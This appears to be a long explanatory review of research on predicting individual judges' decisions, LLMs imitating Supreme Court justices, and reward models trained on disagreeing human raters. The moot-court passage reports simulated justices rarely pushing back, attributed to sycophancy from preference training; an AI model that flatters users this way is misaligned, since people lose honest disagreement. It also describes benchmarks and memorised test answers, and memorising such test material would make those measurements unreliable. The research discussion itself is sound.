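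The comparison between magistrates is more informative. Rulings on two similar cases matched 76 percent of the time when the same magistrate decided both, and about 55 percent of the time when different magistrates did. The 76 percent is only slightly higher than the 71 percent expected for two unrelated cases if every magistrate refused 82.5 percent of personal bonds. Removing the cases that didn't fit a magistrate's pattern would also have made each magistrate look more consistent. Still, the 21-point gap between same-magistrate and different-magistrate pairs is hard to explain if magistrates are interchangeable.

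Some of the trees did transfer between magistrates. One magistrate's trees were wrong on about a quarter of cases, both the magistrate's own and one colleague's. Another magistrate's trees were wrong on only 6 percent of that magistrate's own cases but on a much larger share of two colleagues' cases. This suggests that some judges could share a model while others need their own.

### Judge embeddings in UK employment tribunals

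In *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026) trained one model on all the judges' cases, with an embedding for each judge, instead of building separate models. They used 13,937 UK Employment Tribunal decisions from the same collection as *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, with the same four outcomes. The input is a summary of the facts (about 80 words on average) and a description of the claims (about 32 words). Always guessing "loses" would be right for 44 percent of the test cases, with a macro-F1 of 15.

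Each judge's embedding starts as 48 numbers without meaning. During training, an optimiser adjusts them to improve predictions in that judge's cases, so judges whose identities affect the predictions in similar ways end up with similar numbers. All the judges share the rest of the model, which learns the law and the language from the full set of cases. This resembles partial pooling, although no formula sets how much weight a judge's own cases get relative to the group's.

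The simplest way to use the embedding is to join it to the numbers that represent the text. Sójka and colleagues thought that a judge's identity should matter more for some outcomes than for others, so they added a gate. The model considers eleven detailed outcomes, such as a win on the merits or a claim brought too late. For each outcome k it computes a list of numbers from the text, c_k. It also converts the embedding of judge j into a list of the same length, v_j. The gate is

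g_k = σ(W_a[c_k; v_j] + b_a)

The square brackets mean that the model joins the two lists end to end. W_a and b_a are learned weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model then combines the text and the judge:

ĉ_k = c_k + tanh(W_f[c_k; g_k × v_j] + b_f)

W_f and b_f are also learned, and tanh keeps each number in the adjustment between −1 and 1. If g_k is 0.9, 90% of the judge's information gets through, compared with 10% if it is 0.1. Because the gate depends on the text as well as the judge, the same judge can have a large influence on one case and almost none on another.

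### How much did the judge's identity add?

The table gives the macro-F1 of the main versions. ModernBERT is a fairly small language model that converts text into numbers, and Gemma 4 is a much larger one from Google.

| Version | Without the judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, embedding simply joined on | 49.59 | 43.41 |
| ModernBERT, text "looks up" the embedding (cross-attention) | 49.59 | 48.81 |
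| ModernBERT, gate | 49.59 | 52.66 |
| Gemma 4, judge named in the prompt | 57.22 | 60.07 |
| Gemma 4, judge named in the prompt, detailed outcomes added | 59.17 | 60.12 |
| Gemma 4 as text encoder, gate | not tested | 65.21 |

The best estimate of what the judge adds is about three points of macro-F1, from 49.59 to 52.66, because the models with and without the judge embedding both use ModernBERT and train on the detailed outcomes. However, the other two ways of adding the embedding lowered macro-F1, so the gain depends on the design.

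Even those three points may not all come from the judge. When the gate is completely closed, the second equation still passes the text through an extra learned layer, which might improve predictions by itself. Sójka and colleagues also tuned the gated version at length, but don't say whether they did the same for the version without judges. Shuffling the judges' names among the cases and retraining the gated model would be a simple check. If the score fell back to about 49.6, the gain would have come from the judges.

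The gain could also depend on a few cases, because a quarter of the macro-F1 comes from the "other" outcome, which has only 83 cases in the test set. Suppose a model labels 83 cases as "other" and is right about 25 of them, for an F1 of 30 on that outcome. If it then correctly labelled ten more "other" cases, its F1 on that outcome would rise to 40 and the macro-F1 would rise by 2.4 points, which is most of the gain. However, the weighted F1, which counts common outcomes more heavily, rose by a similar amount, from 62.11 to 64.46, so the gain is less likely to be an accident confined to the rare cases.

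We can learn little about judges from the record score of 65.21. It is 12.6 points higher than the gated ModernBERT model's score, but the main change was the larger encoder. Even when the team left Gemma 4's parameters unchanged and trained only the layers on top, the model scored 58.05. The team never ran the 65.21 model without the judge's identity, so we can't tell whether that information added three points or none.

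### Why did naming the judge in the prompt work less well?

In the versions that write their answer as text, Sójka and colleagues put the judge's name in the prompt and fine-tuned Gemma 4. Without the detailed outcomes, this raised macro-F1 by 2.85 points, almost as much as the gate did for ModernBERT. When they also trained Gemma 4 to write out the detailed outcome, naming the judge added less than one point.

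They attribute this to the model having to express everything in a single stream of text. When it writes both the detailed and the general outcome, the two nearly always agree, so a mistake in one carries over to the other. The gated model predicts the two outcomes in parallel, and training can adjust the judge's embedding directly instead of relying on the model to learn what a judge's name implies.

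This is plausible, but there is a simpler possibility. The judge's name and the detailed outcomes may help with the same cases, in which case adding the second would achieve little in any design. To rule this out, the team would need to remove the judge and the detailed outcomes, separately and together, from the model that scored 65.21. That model also trained for five passes through the data, while the prompted models had three. (The team did test whether the prompted models needed more trainable parameters, and giving them more didn't help.)

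### Swapping the judges

Sójka and colleagues also measured how much each model relied on the judge. They kept the text of a test case the same and replaced the real judge with 32 others, one at a time. Each time, they measured how far the predicted probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence averaged 0.141 for the 65.21 model and 0.055 for the prompted model that also wrote the detailed outcome. With only two outcomes, a divergence of 0.141 corresponds, for example, to a change in a claimant's chance of winning from 60 to 34 percent, and 0.055 to a change from 60 to 43 percent.

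The swap shows that the gated model's predictions depend more on the judge's identity, but not that this makes them more accurate. A model that had overfitted to a handful of cases per judge would also change its predictions a lot. It would be more useful to know how much accuracy falls when the model is given the wrong judge, which the team doesn't report.

The gate's behaviour is also puzzling. Sójka and colleagues designed it to draw on the judge embedding when the text is ambiguous. But the ModernBERT model was most accurate in the cases where the gate was most open, and many of those were default judgments, which a tribunal can give when the employer doesn't respond properly. These don't sound like close cases. Perhaps some judges handle many default judgments, and the model uses the embedding to infer the kind of hearing. If so, the embedding reflects the judge's workload rather than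 how the judge decides, and only random assignment could separate the two.

### A judge with no record

A newly appointed judge has neither a trained model nor a trained embedding, but partial pooling still gives a starting point. In the earlier example, the best estimate for a new judge is the group average of 25 percent, and about two-thirds of new judges would have true rates between 18 and 32 percent. If judges in the same court tend to resemble one another, the court's average is a better starting point than the national average.

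Sójka and colleagues' test set includes judges who were missing from the training data, as a real user's cases would. But they give a single score for known and unknown judges together, so we can't tell how much worse the model does on the unknown ones. Zambrano's results for a pooled model suggest that having no record of a judge lowers the score only modestly. All thirteen judges were new to that model, and it scored between 77 and 79 on average, three to six points below the judges' own models.

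Facts known when a judge is appointed, such as the biographical details that Mahari and Lera used, can also help. Their citation-based embedding isn't available on a judge's first day, because computing it requires the first tenth of the judge's cases.

All of these methods assume that new judges resemble the old ones. That assumption failed in the US immigration courts, where the earlier judges' average grant rate would have been far too high for those who joined after the change of president. The partial pooling formula also assumes that each judge still decides as before, and a weight of 0.92 for a record of 400 cases is justified only if that is true. A forecaster who expects judges to change should give recent cases more weight, which leaves less data on each judge.

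## Can a language model imitate a particular judge?

The judge-specific models described so far were trained on judges' own decisions. With a large language model, a user can skip that step, because the model's training text already includes a great deal about courts and, for famous judges, about the judges themselves. The user can prompt the model, without changing its parameters, by describing a case, naming a justice or summarising that justice's views, and asking how the justice would vote.

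Stiglitz's fine-tuning adjusted the model's parameters to fit the justices' recorded votes. A general model's associations with the name "Gorsuch" may come from his opinions or from newspaper articles about him, and nobody has corrected them against his votes. Without such fine-tuning, a name is also useless if hardly anyone has written about the judge. Sójka and colleagues, who named tribunal judges in the prompt, relied on fine-tuning to teach the model what each name implied. A written profile is more flexible because anyone can compile one from a few dozen rulings.

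If the prompt conveys too little about the judge, the model's own leanings may determine the answer. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked language models how they would have voted in 1,749 Supreme Court cases decided since 2006, then placed the models and the justices on one left–right line. The models clustered more tightly than the justices, and all of the models fell to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. A prompt to imitate Clarence Thomas therefore has to move a model a long way from its default answers, while an imitation of a moderate liberal could look successful even if the prompt had no effect.

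### A profile instead of a name

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tested profiles without names. Their benchmark, LePhilBench, contains 489 Supreme Court cases from December 2005 to June 2025, each with exactly one opinion for the Court and one dissent. The test set covers the eleven justices who had written the most opinions. It includes the five most recent cases in which each wrote for the Court and the five most recent in which each wrote the dissent, 110 cases in all.

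A justice's profile has fourteen numbers, one for each dispute about law, such as whether judges should follow a law's text or its purpose, or whether the Constitution's meaning is fixed. A language model reads each of the justice's earlier opinions and, on each dispute, marks it −1 for one side, +1 for the other, or 0 if it is unclear. The justice's score on a dispute is the average of the marks that aren't zero. If 12 of a justice's 20 earlier opinions favoured text, three favoured purpose and five were unclear, the justice would score (3 − 12) / 15 = −0.6 on that dispute. These marks are rough. Three law-trained annotators who read the test opinions agreed with one another 69 percent of the time, and the models agreed with the annotators nearly as often.

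The model then receives the facts of a case, its central yes-or-no question and the profile of one of the two authors, and has to predict that author's answer. The prompt leaves out the author's name and whether the author wrote for the Court or in dissent. Each case appears twice, once for each author, and the two correct answers are opposites. Without a profile, the two inputs are identical, so a model that repeats its answer gets one right and one wrong, and accuracy is 50 percent by construction.

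Zheng and colleagues tested ten models. The table gives seven of them and the average of all ten.

| Model | Sided with the Court, no profile | Right on the Court's author, with profile | Right on the dissenter, with profile | Right overall, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.9% | 89.1% | 53.3% | 71.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 92.7% | 80.0% | 57.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 92.4% | 84.5% | 49.4% | 67.0% |
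| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 81.5% | 48.8% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.2% | 88.2% | 35.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 76.7% | 76.4% | 37.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 91.5% | 82.7% | 20.3% | 51.5% |
| Average of all ten | 90.9% | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |

On average, the profile lowered the models' scores by eight points for the Court's authors and raised them by 31 for the dissenters, but the models still got most dissenters wrong. The averages imply that in at least 42 percent of cases a model gave the same answer for both authors, although the two had disagreed. With only 110 cases, chance could move the best model's score by about six points in either direction, so the order of the top few models is uncertain.

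Giving recent opinions more weight, in case justices change over time, made little difference. Halving an opinion's weight for every five years since it was written raised the average gain from 11.7 to 11.9 points. Using only the latest clear opinion on each dispute cut the gain to 8.8 points, presumably because a single opinion is too noisy.

Half of the authors the models had to predict are dissenters, a much larger share than is usual for the Court. Suppose a justice sides with the Court in four cases out of five. At the average rates in the table, the eight points lost on each of those four cases would roughly cancel the 31 points gained on the fifth. The profile would then not help predict that justice's votes, unless the models without the profile did worse on new cases than on these old ones.

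### Did the models remember the rulings?

They would probably do worse. Without a profile, it is sensible to guess that a justice sided with the Court, because most justices are in the majority. But a model has to identify the majority's answer to make that guess. Always giving the more common of "yes" and "no" would have matched the Court in only 57 percent of the test cases, while the models matched it in 91 percent.

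One possible explanation is that the Court's answer is usually the stronger one in law, and a capable model can work that out from the facts. The other is that the models learned the Court's answers in training. All ten models date from 2026, after the last of the test cases, and many people have written about the Court's rulings online. Zheng and colleagues take the second view, writing that the models "mostly recall" the Court's answer.

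Memory is the better explanation. Every test case divided the justices, which should make the winner harder to predict than in an ordinary case. Yet the models identified the winner more often than Stiglitz's model or the FantasySCOTUS crowd did over a whole term. If merit explained the result, the same models should forecast about nine in ten of the Court's future divided cases, which would be an extraordinary record. Models also don't track the Court this closely when asked for their own votes. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that most models agreed about equally often with justices appointed by Democrats and by Republicans.

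The LePhilBench prompt told the models not to use the actual outcome, but an instruction can't delete what a model has memorised. The wording of the questions may also have helped the models a little, since Zheng and colleagues revised the questions after the rulings so that the two opinions would imply opposite answers.

Memory of the outcome can't by itself explain the gain from the profiles, because the models must have matched profiles to sides better than chance. As Zheng and colleagues point out, a profile that merely confused the models would have made them side with the Court less often but left overall accuracy at 50 percent.

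Memory could still have helped with the matching. Fourteen numbers are nearly enough to identify a judge when there are only about a dozen candidates. If a model can recognise Thomas from his profile, and its training text covered the case, it can simply report his vote. Even without recognising him, a model that has memorised a conservative ruling could infer that a liberal profile belongs to the dissenter. It couldn't do this in a new case because it would have no ruling to start from.

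Zheng and colleagues accept that a model might identify the justice, and they suggest testing unfamiliar cases and altered profiles. A model that reasons from the profile should change its answer when the profile changes, even if the new answer contradicts the real vote. Testing obscure judges would also help. Profiles would be most useful for them because their names give a model little information, but LePhilBench covers some of the most famous judges in the world.

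Zheng and colleagues did test whether the profiles simply capture political ideology. One of the fourteen disputes is explicitly between American conservatism and liberalism, and removing it reduced the gain from 11.9 points to 10.1. But several other disputes, such as whether the law may treat groups differently to correct disadvantages, divide the justices along similar lines. The ideology dispute was also one of the two on which the annotators agreed least, so removing it may have eliminated more noise than ideology.

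A harder test would compare justices with similar politics. Sarah Isgur, a legal analyst who edits SCOTUSblog, calls Brett Kavanaugh and Neil Gorsuch the Court's closest thing to a twin study (Isgur, in *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*). They went to the same high school and clerked for the same justice in the same term, and the same president nominated them within eighteen months. Yet in 2025 they agreed in only half of the closely divided cases. When the Court stopped President Trump from taking control of the National Guard in Illinois, Kavanaugh voted against the president and Gorsuch for him. In the case on worldwide tariffs, the two switched sides, while every other justice voted for or against the president as before. A model that relied only on ideology would predict the same vote for both men. If profiles of the two justices led a model to predict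 their different votes in cases it hadn't memorised, that would be good evidence that the profiles captured more than ideology.

### Forecasts of undecided cases

A test counts as forecasting only if the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, comes before the decision and the model can't find later text in its prompt or on the web. Prompting with a judge's name creates a further problem for old cases. If a model is asked how Roberts would vote in a case from 2012, its answer draws on what he has done since, even if it has never encountered that case. LePhilBench partly avoids this by building each profile only from earlier opinions.

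In *Predicting the Court*, Hayley Stillwell and Sean Harrington tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on the term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before the term opened, so their training can't have included its decisions. Unless the models could search the web, their predictions are fair forecasts. Much of their accuracy came from the Court's ordinary ideological divisions. They also predicted too many such divisions, especially in politically prominent cases, which the Court often decided on narrow, technical grounds.

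Isgur found the same error for the previous term, 2024–25, when she gave a popular AI model the briefs from every case. The model predicted that 21 percent of decisions would be unanimous and 42 percent would be 6–3. The actual figures were 42 and 15 percent. If the model had memorised the rulings, it should have got the splits roughly right, so its errors suggest that it was guessing rather than recalling them. Isgur's figures concern the size of the majority, which a model can get wrong while still picking the winner, so they don't establish her conclusion that language models are "notoriously bad" at predicting outcomes.

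The usual accuracy scores barely penalize this mistake. Suppose a model predicts that the six conservatives will outvote the three liberals, and all nine justices then vote with the conservatives. The model gets credit for the case and for six of the nine votes, or 67 percent, though it was wrong about whether the justices disagreed. When the Court splits 6–3 along party lines, the same prediction gets all nine votes right, even though making it requires no analysis of the case. Comparing the model with a rule that uses only the justices' ideology scores would show how much the model adds. Legalytics, a newsletter on the Court, included ideology scores in its analysis of the 495 votes in the 2025 term's signed decisions.

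Isgur blames the news media. She cites a study which found that words such as "Republican" and "liberal" became three times as common in coverage of the Court between 1980 and 2023, and models learn from that coverage. Her explanation is plausible, though she doesn't test it. Imitating the justices one at a time may also contribute. Justices who disagree on a broad question can negotiate a narrow ruling that avoids it and that they can all sign, but separate forecasts for each justice leave out that negotiation.

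Amit Haim and colleagues also used prompts in *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* (2026), an unpublished study that Stiglitz describes in a footnote. Their models correctly predicted between 76 and 82 percent of cases from the term that began in October 2023, slightly below the human crowd. The best roughly matched Stiglitz's fine-tuned model, although he tested his on a different term. If prompting can work as well as fine-tuning, predicting case outcomes may not require training on the justices' votes. But the term Haim's team used ended in July 2024, and most leading models in use by 2026 have later training cutoffs. Stiglitz doesn't say which models the team used, so their scores could reflect forecasting, recall of decisions in the training data, or both.

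Publishing a prediction before the ruling removes the doubt. The Economist began doing this in the summer of 2025 with a tool it calls SCOTUSbot. For the following term, it worked with the forecasting website Good Judgment Open to let people compete against language models in the *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025). In spring 2026, months before the ruling was due, SCOTUSbot predicted that Trump would lose his case on birthright citizenship, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings 'shows we're way too predictable'*. Always guessing "reverse" would have predicted a win for him, because the lower courts had ruled against him.

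A single forecast, right or wrong, is weak evidence of accuracy. The Economist also concentrates on headline cases, so even a full season of SCOTUSbot's forecasts wouldn't show how accurate it is on the technical disputes that fill much of the Court's calendar. Headline cases are also where Stillwell and Harrington found the most falsely predicted ideological splits. Sotomayor was responding to the general success of such systems when she worried that the justices were not opening their minds to new ideas. The excess of predicted splits, however, suggests that the justices are less predictable along party lines than language models' forecasts imply.

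Lawyers have tried the same approach with commercial products. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) tested three legal AI platforms on *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police access to phone location data. The platforms received the same materials after oral argument but before the ruling, and all three predicted the same result. These were also true forecasts, but they aren't independent if the platforms run on similar underlying models.

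### Playing a justice at oral argument

Lawyers preparing for the Supreme Court rehearse in moot courts, where colleagues or former judges play the justices. Neal Katyal, who argued against Trump's tariffs in 2025, said in a TED Talk that he had also practised with an AI system called Harvey. He said that he trained it on 25 years of the justices' questions and everything they had written, and that it predicted the broad outline of the oral argument.

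In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested how well general models can imitate individual justices, using 62 cases argued in the first half of 2024. Each simulator received the facts, the legal question, the argument so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, and had to produce what that justice would say. Some simulators got no information about the justice beyond the name, while others also got a short description of the justice's philosophy and politics. A third kind was an agent that could search the case files and look up the justice's voting record before answering.

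The best simulators produced convincing questions but often missed parts of the legal issues. In *Facts & Fictions*, a summary of the results, Zhang and colleagues report that human evaluators, including law students, often found the simulated questions as convincing as the real ones. Most models detected over 80 percent of the logical errors in seven of ten categories, and their questions touched on more than 60 percent of the legal issues that the justices had raised. But when a question had to cover every part of an issue to count, the best model scored only 41 percent. Josh Blackman, the founder of FantasySCOTUS, similarly said of Katyal's examples that many of Harvey's questions shared only a topic with the real ones.

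None of these scores shows that a simulator can imitate a particular justice. Zhang and colleagues measured how many issues the models covered by generating questions for all nine justices and comparing them with the issues in the whole section of argument. A simulator could therefore score well even if it assigned issues to the wrong justices. A question can also sound realistic for the Supreme Court even if any of the nine might have asked it.

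The simulated questions were also less varied than real ones. The models almost never produced hypotheticals, in which a justice invents a new set of facts to test how far a lawyer's rule would go. Hypotheticals were one of Stephen Breyer's most recognisable habits, so an imitation of him without them is incomplete, even if the description of his philosophy is accurate.

Simulators did worst when Zhang and colleagues rewrote the lawyer's last statement so that any real justice would object. Even the best simulators pushed back less than 40 percent of the time when the lawyer broke courtroom decorum. They objected less than 10 percent of the time when the lawyer began arguing for the opposing side or made political remarks that clashed with the known views of the justice being simulated. The political remarks come closest to testing whether a model can imitate a particular justice, because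 the right reaction depends on which justice hears them.

Memorised transcripts could have inflated some of the good results but can't explain the bad ones. The Court publishes its transcripts on the day of argument. Llama 3.3's training data end in December 2023, before any of these arguments, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's continue for about another year, so it may have been trained on the real questions. The rewritten statements appear in no transcript, so the models had to predict the justice's reaction without having seen it.

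Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of pushback to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. They trace it to training on human preferences, which tends to discourage disagreement. If they are right, a model prompted to play a hostile justice falls short partly because its earlier training rewarded the agreeable answers that raters preferred.

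## What does a reward model learn when its raters disagree?

Several people often rate the same pair of AI outputs, and developers usually combine their choices into one majority verdict before training a reward model. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual choices behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters gave each answer in about 12,000 pairs a score from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a strong one.

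A pair of answers was divisive if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had a strong preference. This was true of 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Each answer had a rater who strongly preferred it in 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. A version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily gave 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so developers who used it would have overestimated how much raters agreed.

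Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divisive pairs and listed the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Literary or aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
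| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than rater mistakes. The table makes this plausible, but even when one answer is much longer, a reader can't tell whether length decided anyone's choice. Some raters might also have chosen differently the next day. As with the 1974 sentencing experiment, separating lasting preferences from passing ones would require asking the same people twice.

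Experts can disagree even more. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, their preferences between two proposals matched those of researchers in the other pair 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After it, agreement was 49 percent across all preferences and 68 percent for those held with strong confidence, so most of the rise to 68 percent came from discarding the judgments that researchers were less sure of.

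The recorded discussions give better evidence about the causes of disagreement than Zhang and colleagues had. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause. In 17 percent, a researcher had misread the proposal, in 6 percent both found it confusing, and in 9 percent one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, caused 23 percent, and giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty caused 21 percent. Careful rereading could fix the misreadings, but it wouldn't settle disagreements about how much each criterion matters.

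### How accurate can a pooled model be?

Disagreement among raters limits a pooled model's accuracy, just as a judge's inconsistency limits the accuracy of a model of that judge. If 80 percent of raters prefer one answer, the pooled model can match at most 80 percent of their choices.

This limit can be higher than the rate at which raters agree with one another. If 80 percent of raters make the same choice, two randomly chosen raters are both in the majority or both in the minority 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time. A model that has learned the majority's choice matches a randomly chosen rater 80 percent of the time, so it predicts a rater better than another rater's choice does.

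But raters would also agree 68 percent of the time if they were unanimous on 36 percent of pairs and evenly split on the rest. No pooled model could then be right more than 68 percent of the time. In general, if raters agree at rate a, a pooled model's maximum accuracy is between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. For the safety researchers' first scores, that maximum is between 53 and 62 percent.

The standard reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested matched individual raters' choices 64 to 68 percent of the time. On MultiPref, two published reward models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did slightly worse than an 8-billion-parameter model that the team had trained on that dataset's majority verdicts. Size doesn't seem to have been the main limit on accuracy, although the smaller model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data.

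Baig and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the safety researchers' judgments. They kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident about after discussion. They estimate that other researchers would match these labels 77 percent of the time. The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60 percent of them.

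Even 60 percent is weak evidence of skill. Someone guessing at random would get at least 55 of the 92 pairs right about 4 percent of the time, and among 19 people guessing, there is about an even chance that at least one would do so. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which are among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents, scored near chance. With so few pairs, any score between about 40 and 60 percent is hard to distinguish from guessing.

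Fable 5 may still have some skill, because its accuracy rose from 48 to 60 percent when it used more reasoning. It got 69 percent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. That leaves only about four right among the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, where guessing would get about nine. Baig and colleagues found that models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, though the researchers had been told not to focus on directness. When Baig's team removed the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points, so some of the errors seem to come from applying the wrong standard.

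Discussion also improved the human figure, and the models didn't have that advantage. In the comments on *TASTE*, one author accepted that a fairer conclusion would compare the models with pairs of researchers after a discussion.

A model that predicts researchers' judgments badly may still be good at research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models on the results of experiments they designed for eight AI research tasks. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human attempts with less than half the experimental compute. These tasks differ from judging safety proposals, so the two benchmarks don't contradict each other. However, a low score for agreement with experts could mean that the model is wrong, the experts are wrong, or the model and the experts value different things.

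### Can the scores reveal that raters disagree?

A pooled reward model could in principle represent disagreement by giving similar scores to two answers that split its raters, as in the butcher's case. But it also has to predict which new pairs will divide people.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by treating a small gap between two answers' scores as a prediction that raters would disagree. They measured how often a divisive pair had a smaller gap than a pair on which raters agreed. Guessing would score 0.5, and the standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every rater's choice instead of the majority verdict didn't help. An AI system trained on these scores would therefore be pushed towards one side of a divisive question about as strongly as towards an answer that nearly everyone prefers.

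Language models used as judges have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested one on MultiPref, and it picked a winner in 74 percent of divisive pairs and 73 percent of pairs on which raters agreed. When raters disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the model preferred the complying answer 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent.

### Why a pooled model can rank the majority's favourite second

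Suppose 55 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 45 percent rank them B, C, A. Each rater always chooses according to their own ranking, and developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair. Raters then choose A over B 55 percent of the time, A over C 55 percent of the time, and B over C every time.

Adding each answer's share of the choices in its two comparisons gives A 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, B 0.45 + 1 = 1.45, and C 0.45 + 0 = 0.45. A pooled reward model will therefore score B highest, although most raters prefer A to B.

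This follows from a theorem that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved about "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input. The rater's identity is one example. They showed that a pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average chance of winning against the other answers. (The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way.)

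This happens because the model has only one score for each answer. Three scores have only two independent gaps between them, so they can't in general reproduce three voting shares. The best fit instead preserves each answer's total votes. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the example gives these predictions.

| Contest | Raters who prefer the first answer | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
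| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model is badly calibrated even on its training data, and more data would not help. B ranks ahead of A only because C is included, even though nobody ranks C first. Without C, A would beat B 55 to 45. With C, A would come first only if developers compared A with B more than 4.5 times as often as they compared each of the other pairs. The ranking therefore depends partly on which answers developers choose to show to raters.

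In voting theory, A is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can reject such an option. It also notes that the comparison with voting is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an enormous range of answers and changes as developers collect more data.

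Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair of answers is compared equally often, and the model can give each answer any score. Real raters compare only a few answers to each prompt, so the model has to infer the other scores from similar cases. Borda count therefore indicates what pooled training tends towards, but it won't exactly predict a real model's ranking.

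### When is that a good compromise?

Choosing B may be sensible. Suppose the majority values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the minority values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. The average value is about 0.95 for B and 0.55 for A. The majority loses only 0.1 by getting B instead of A, and the minority avoids an answer it considers worthless.

Now suppose the majority values B at only 0.1, with A still at 1 and C at 0, and the minority values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0.8. The rankings haven't changed, so the raters make the same choices and the model still ranks B first. But the average value is now 0.91 for A and about 0.51 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average value from only the raters' choices.

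They also show that pooling gives the right ranking if the hidden differences between raters behave like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. Occasional lapses of attention might fit that description. Pooling fails when an answer matters much more to some people than to others.

Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The majority loses little by reading about the grants, while the minority may lose a lot by not hearing about them, but a comparison counts both preferences equally. Majority rule wouldn't help, because with only two options it gives the same result as Borda count.

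Giving little weight to strong feelings can also be useful. If a few raters passionately wanted dangerous instructions, developers would not want that wish to outweigh everyone else's mild objection. A better statistical method can't settle whether an AI system should maximise average value, because that is an ethical choice.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the whole majority in the first example pretended to rank the answers A, C, B, the totals would be 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, so A would win. Paid raters who see one pair at a time seldom know enough to do this, but an organised group of users giving feedback might.

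### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one score. In the simpler version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the predicted chance that a rater prefers a is 92 percent. If both standard deviations are 2, it falls to 64 percent. The other version divides the scores into steps and predicts a probability for each.

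They tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which instruction applied. In the simpler version, the visible text explained 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone, and 77 percent when it was trained on the harmlessness comparisons alone. It explained only 53 percent when the model was trained on both, a drop that correctly indicated missing information.

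The spread also lets developers score an answer cautiously. Siththaranjan and colleagues used each answer's first percentile, the score that only 1 percent of the model's predicted scores fall below. They checked how often the model, with these scores, ranked a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to defeat safety training.

| Model trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
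|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Stepped scores, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Stepped scores, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The safety improvement came from penalising answers with a wide spread of predicted scores. When scored by their averages alone, both versions that predicted a distribution did worse than the ordinary model. The experiment also involved two instructions that the researchers knew about, and detecting differences in taste among raters with the same instructions is harder.

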